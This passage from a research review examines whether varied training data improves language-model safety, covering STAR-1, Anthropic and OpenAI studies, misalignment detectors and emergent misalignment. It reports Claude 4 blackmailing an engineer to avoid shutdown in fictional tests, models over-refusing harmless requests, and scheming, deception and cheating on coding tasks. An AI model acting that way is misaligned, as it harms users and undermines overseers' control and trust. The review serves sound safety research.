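if both shares are at least average, and zero otherwise. The researchers repeatedly removed the example with the highest score. For instance, an example from a source with 20% of the data and a category with 30% would score 0.06. An example from the same source but an underrepresented category would score zero and stay in the dataset.

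Training on the dataset raised the average rate of safe responses across five reasoning models by 40 percentage points, while performance on reasoning tests fell by about one point on average. The table shows safety rates for the two smallest models and compares the dataset with SafeChain, an earlier dataset for reasoning models.

| Training data | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
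| No added safety data | 35.8% | 45.4% |
| SafeChain, 1,000 random examples | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 examples | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| STAR-1's pool, 1,000 medium-rated examples | 76.0% | 83.9% |
| STAR-1 | 90.3% | 93.3% |

The comparisons support the quality filter, and probably also the style of reasoning. Removing the reasoning from the training responses lowered the safety rate by an average of 18.5 points across three reasoning models. None of the comparisons tests the diversity rule. The researchers could have tested it by training another model on 1,000 examples drawn at random from the 2,368 that passed the filter. The rule may have contributed to the gap between STAR-1 and the medium-rated examples, since the paper doesn't say whether they also applied the rule to those examples.

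STAR-1 contains only harmful requests, and the models trained on it refused too many harmless ones. When Wang, Tu and colleagues added up to 915 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, two models' average score for avoiding over-refusal on XSTest rose from 68.9% to 78.1%. Their average safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%, so a developer who measured only safety would conclude that the more varied dataset was worse. The harmless examples in WildJailbreak did not produce this tradeoff.

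### Narrow data that transfers

So far, breadth has mattered because models did badly on requests unlike their safety data. Anthropic found the same problem with agents, models that act by using software tools. In fictional tests, Claude 4 sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which was mostly ordinary chat with no tool use.

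The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts similar to the tests, in which the assistant had a chance to do something unethical and did not take it. This lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also included ethical reasoning lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger dataset of the same kind lowered it to about 1%.

A dataset that hardly resembled the tests did equally well with 3 million tokens, about 1/28 as many as the largest set of test-like scenarios. It consists of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the model for advice, so the model never has to act. The model trained on it also did better in a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour.

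The quality of the responses mattered most. Before training, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour. The misalignment rate was 19% without this step, but only 2% without a similar step that improved the prompts.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that data quality and diversity are both crucial. Their evidence for diversity comes from reinforcement learning. They added tool descriptions to chat-based safety training and used more varied system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model). This substantially reduced misaligned behaviour in agent tests, even though the tools were of no use for the training requests. Because they changed the tools and the system prompts together, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from variety and how much from showing the model some tools. Anthropic has also reported that simple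 single-turn conversations can improve behaviour in complex agent tasks if the model has first trained on documents about its intended values.

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI studied breadth on a larger scale. They wrote training conversations for 15 desirable traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, across 12 domains, including health, law and engineering. They used this data for 5% of a reinforcement learning run and compared the resulting model with one trained on ordinary data alone, using the same amount of compute. The model trained with the trait data did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant.

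Another model received only health conversations in that 5%, yet it improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on coding tasks. Good behaviour can therefore spread well beyond the domain in the training data. The other 11 domains may still be useful. The 17 improvements can't be compared directly with the broad model's 44, which include health evaluations, and health conversations can call for many different traits.

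A diversity score based on subject matter would be much lower for the health-only data than for the full dataset. It would not reflect that training on either one rewards good behavior when it is difficult.

### Computed scores for related outcomes

*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) has the closest result to a correlation between a diversity score and safety. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to make the model write examples of a fault, such as flattering the user. They then trained detectors for that fault on the examples and measured how well the detectors worked.

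They wanted to predict which adjustments would produce useful data before training a detector. They first used a rating that combined how often the text showed the fault with how coherent it was, then added a diversity score. Adding a score based on distinct n-grams raised the rating's correlation with detector performance from 0.38 to 0.43 for flattery and from about −0.05 to 0.27 for unfaithful text. For unfaithful text, coherence alone was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.60.

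Across all the tests, the highest correlation for a rating that included diversity was 0.49. Each correlation was based on 28 datasets, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the correlation of 0.43, for example, runs from about 0.07 to 0.69. These correlations are also for a combined rating, not for diversity alone. A good detector can block a model's unsafe answers without making the model itself safer.

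Broader training data doesn't reliably help detectors catch unfamiliar failures either. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) trained detectors on several kinds of failure and tested them on a kind left out of training. More diverse training data consistently helped them catch scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. For other kinds of failure, it made little difference or lowered the share they caught.

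Fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken a model's existing safety training, and the effect of diversity here is also uncertain. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) compared fine-tuning data written by one language model with data written by several. When small models wrote the data, two Llama models gave more harmful answers after training on the single-source version. But the paper calls the overall effect on safety "less clear-cut" than the effect on vocabulary variety, because the safety effect depended on the size of the models that wrote the data and on how deceptive the test prompts were.

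A diversity score might also be the wrong kind of measure for predicting whether safety training will last. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) proposes that safety training is more fragile when its data closely resembles the data used for later fine-tuning. To test this, the researchers selected the safety examples most and least similar to the later data. No score computed from the safety data alone could measure this similarity, because it also depends on the later data.

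### When the data teaches bad behaviour

Varied examples can help a model learn a general lesson instead of memorising particular answers, as in the string-replacement task. This explanation doesn't depend on whether the lesson is good, so if it holds in general, varied examples of harmful behaviour should also make that behaviour spread to more situations than a few repeated examples would.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task can make it behave badly on unrelated prompts, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2025 with models trained to write insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models.

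They also found that the misalignment appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning the original task. This complicates comparisons between varied and repetitive data, because datasets with more distinct examples are often larger, and models usually train longer on larger datasets. To attribute the misalignment to variety, researchers have to change the number of unique examples while keeping the number of training steps the same.

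*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) seems to show the opposite, using a computed score for the average similarity between harmful training responses within each of 13 categories. Models became more unsafe in categories where the responses were more alike, such as malware (average similarity 0.80), than in more varied ones, such as legal opinions (0.64). The researchers conclude that uniform data undoes safety training more effectively. However, the categories also differ in subject matter, and some kinds of harm may be easier for a model to learn than others. The tests also covered the same kinds of harm as the training data, whereas variety should matter most for behaviour that spreads to new kinds of harm.

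Training on correct answers can reverse misalignment even when the answers cover a different subject from the data that caused it. In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a small number of correct answers suppressed the misalignment of a model trained on insecure code, and answers from a different domain worked as well as correct code. Jagadeesh and colleagues' broad training offered some protection in advance. When they later trained their model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, its behaviour on alignment evaluations worsened less than the baseline model's.

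Measuring how far misalignment spreads is difficult. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the usual misalignment rates depend heavily on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. Across eight open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. A diversity score that correlated with the overall rate might therefore not predict whether a model would become deceptive or start giving dangerous advice.
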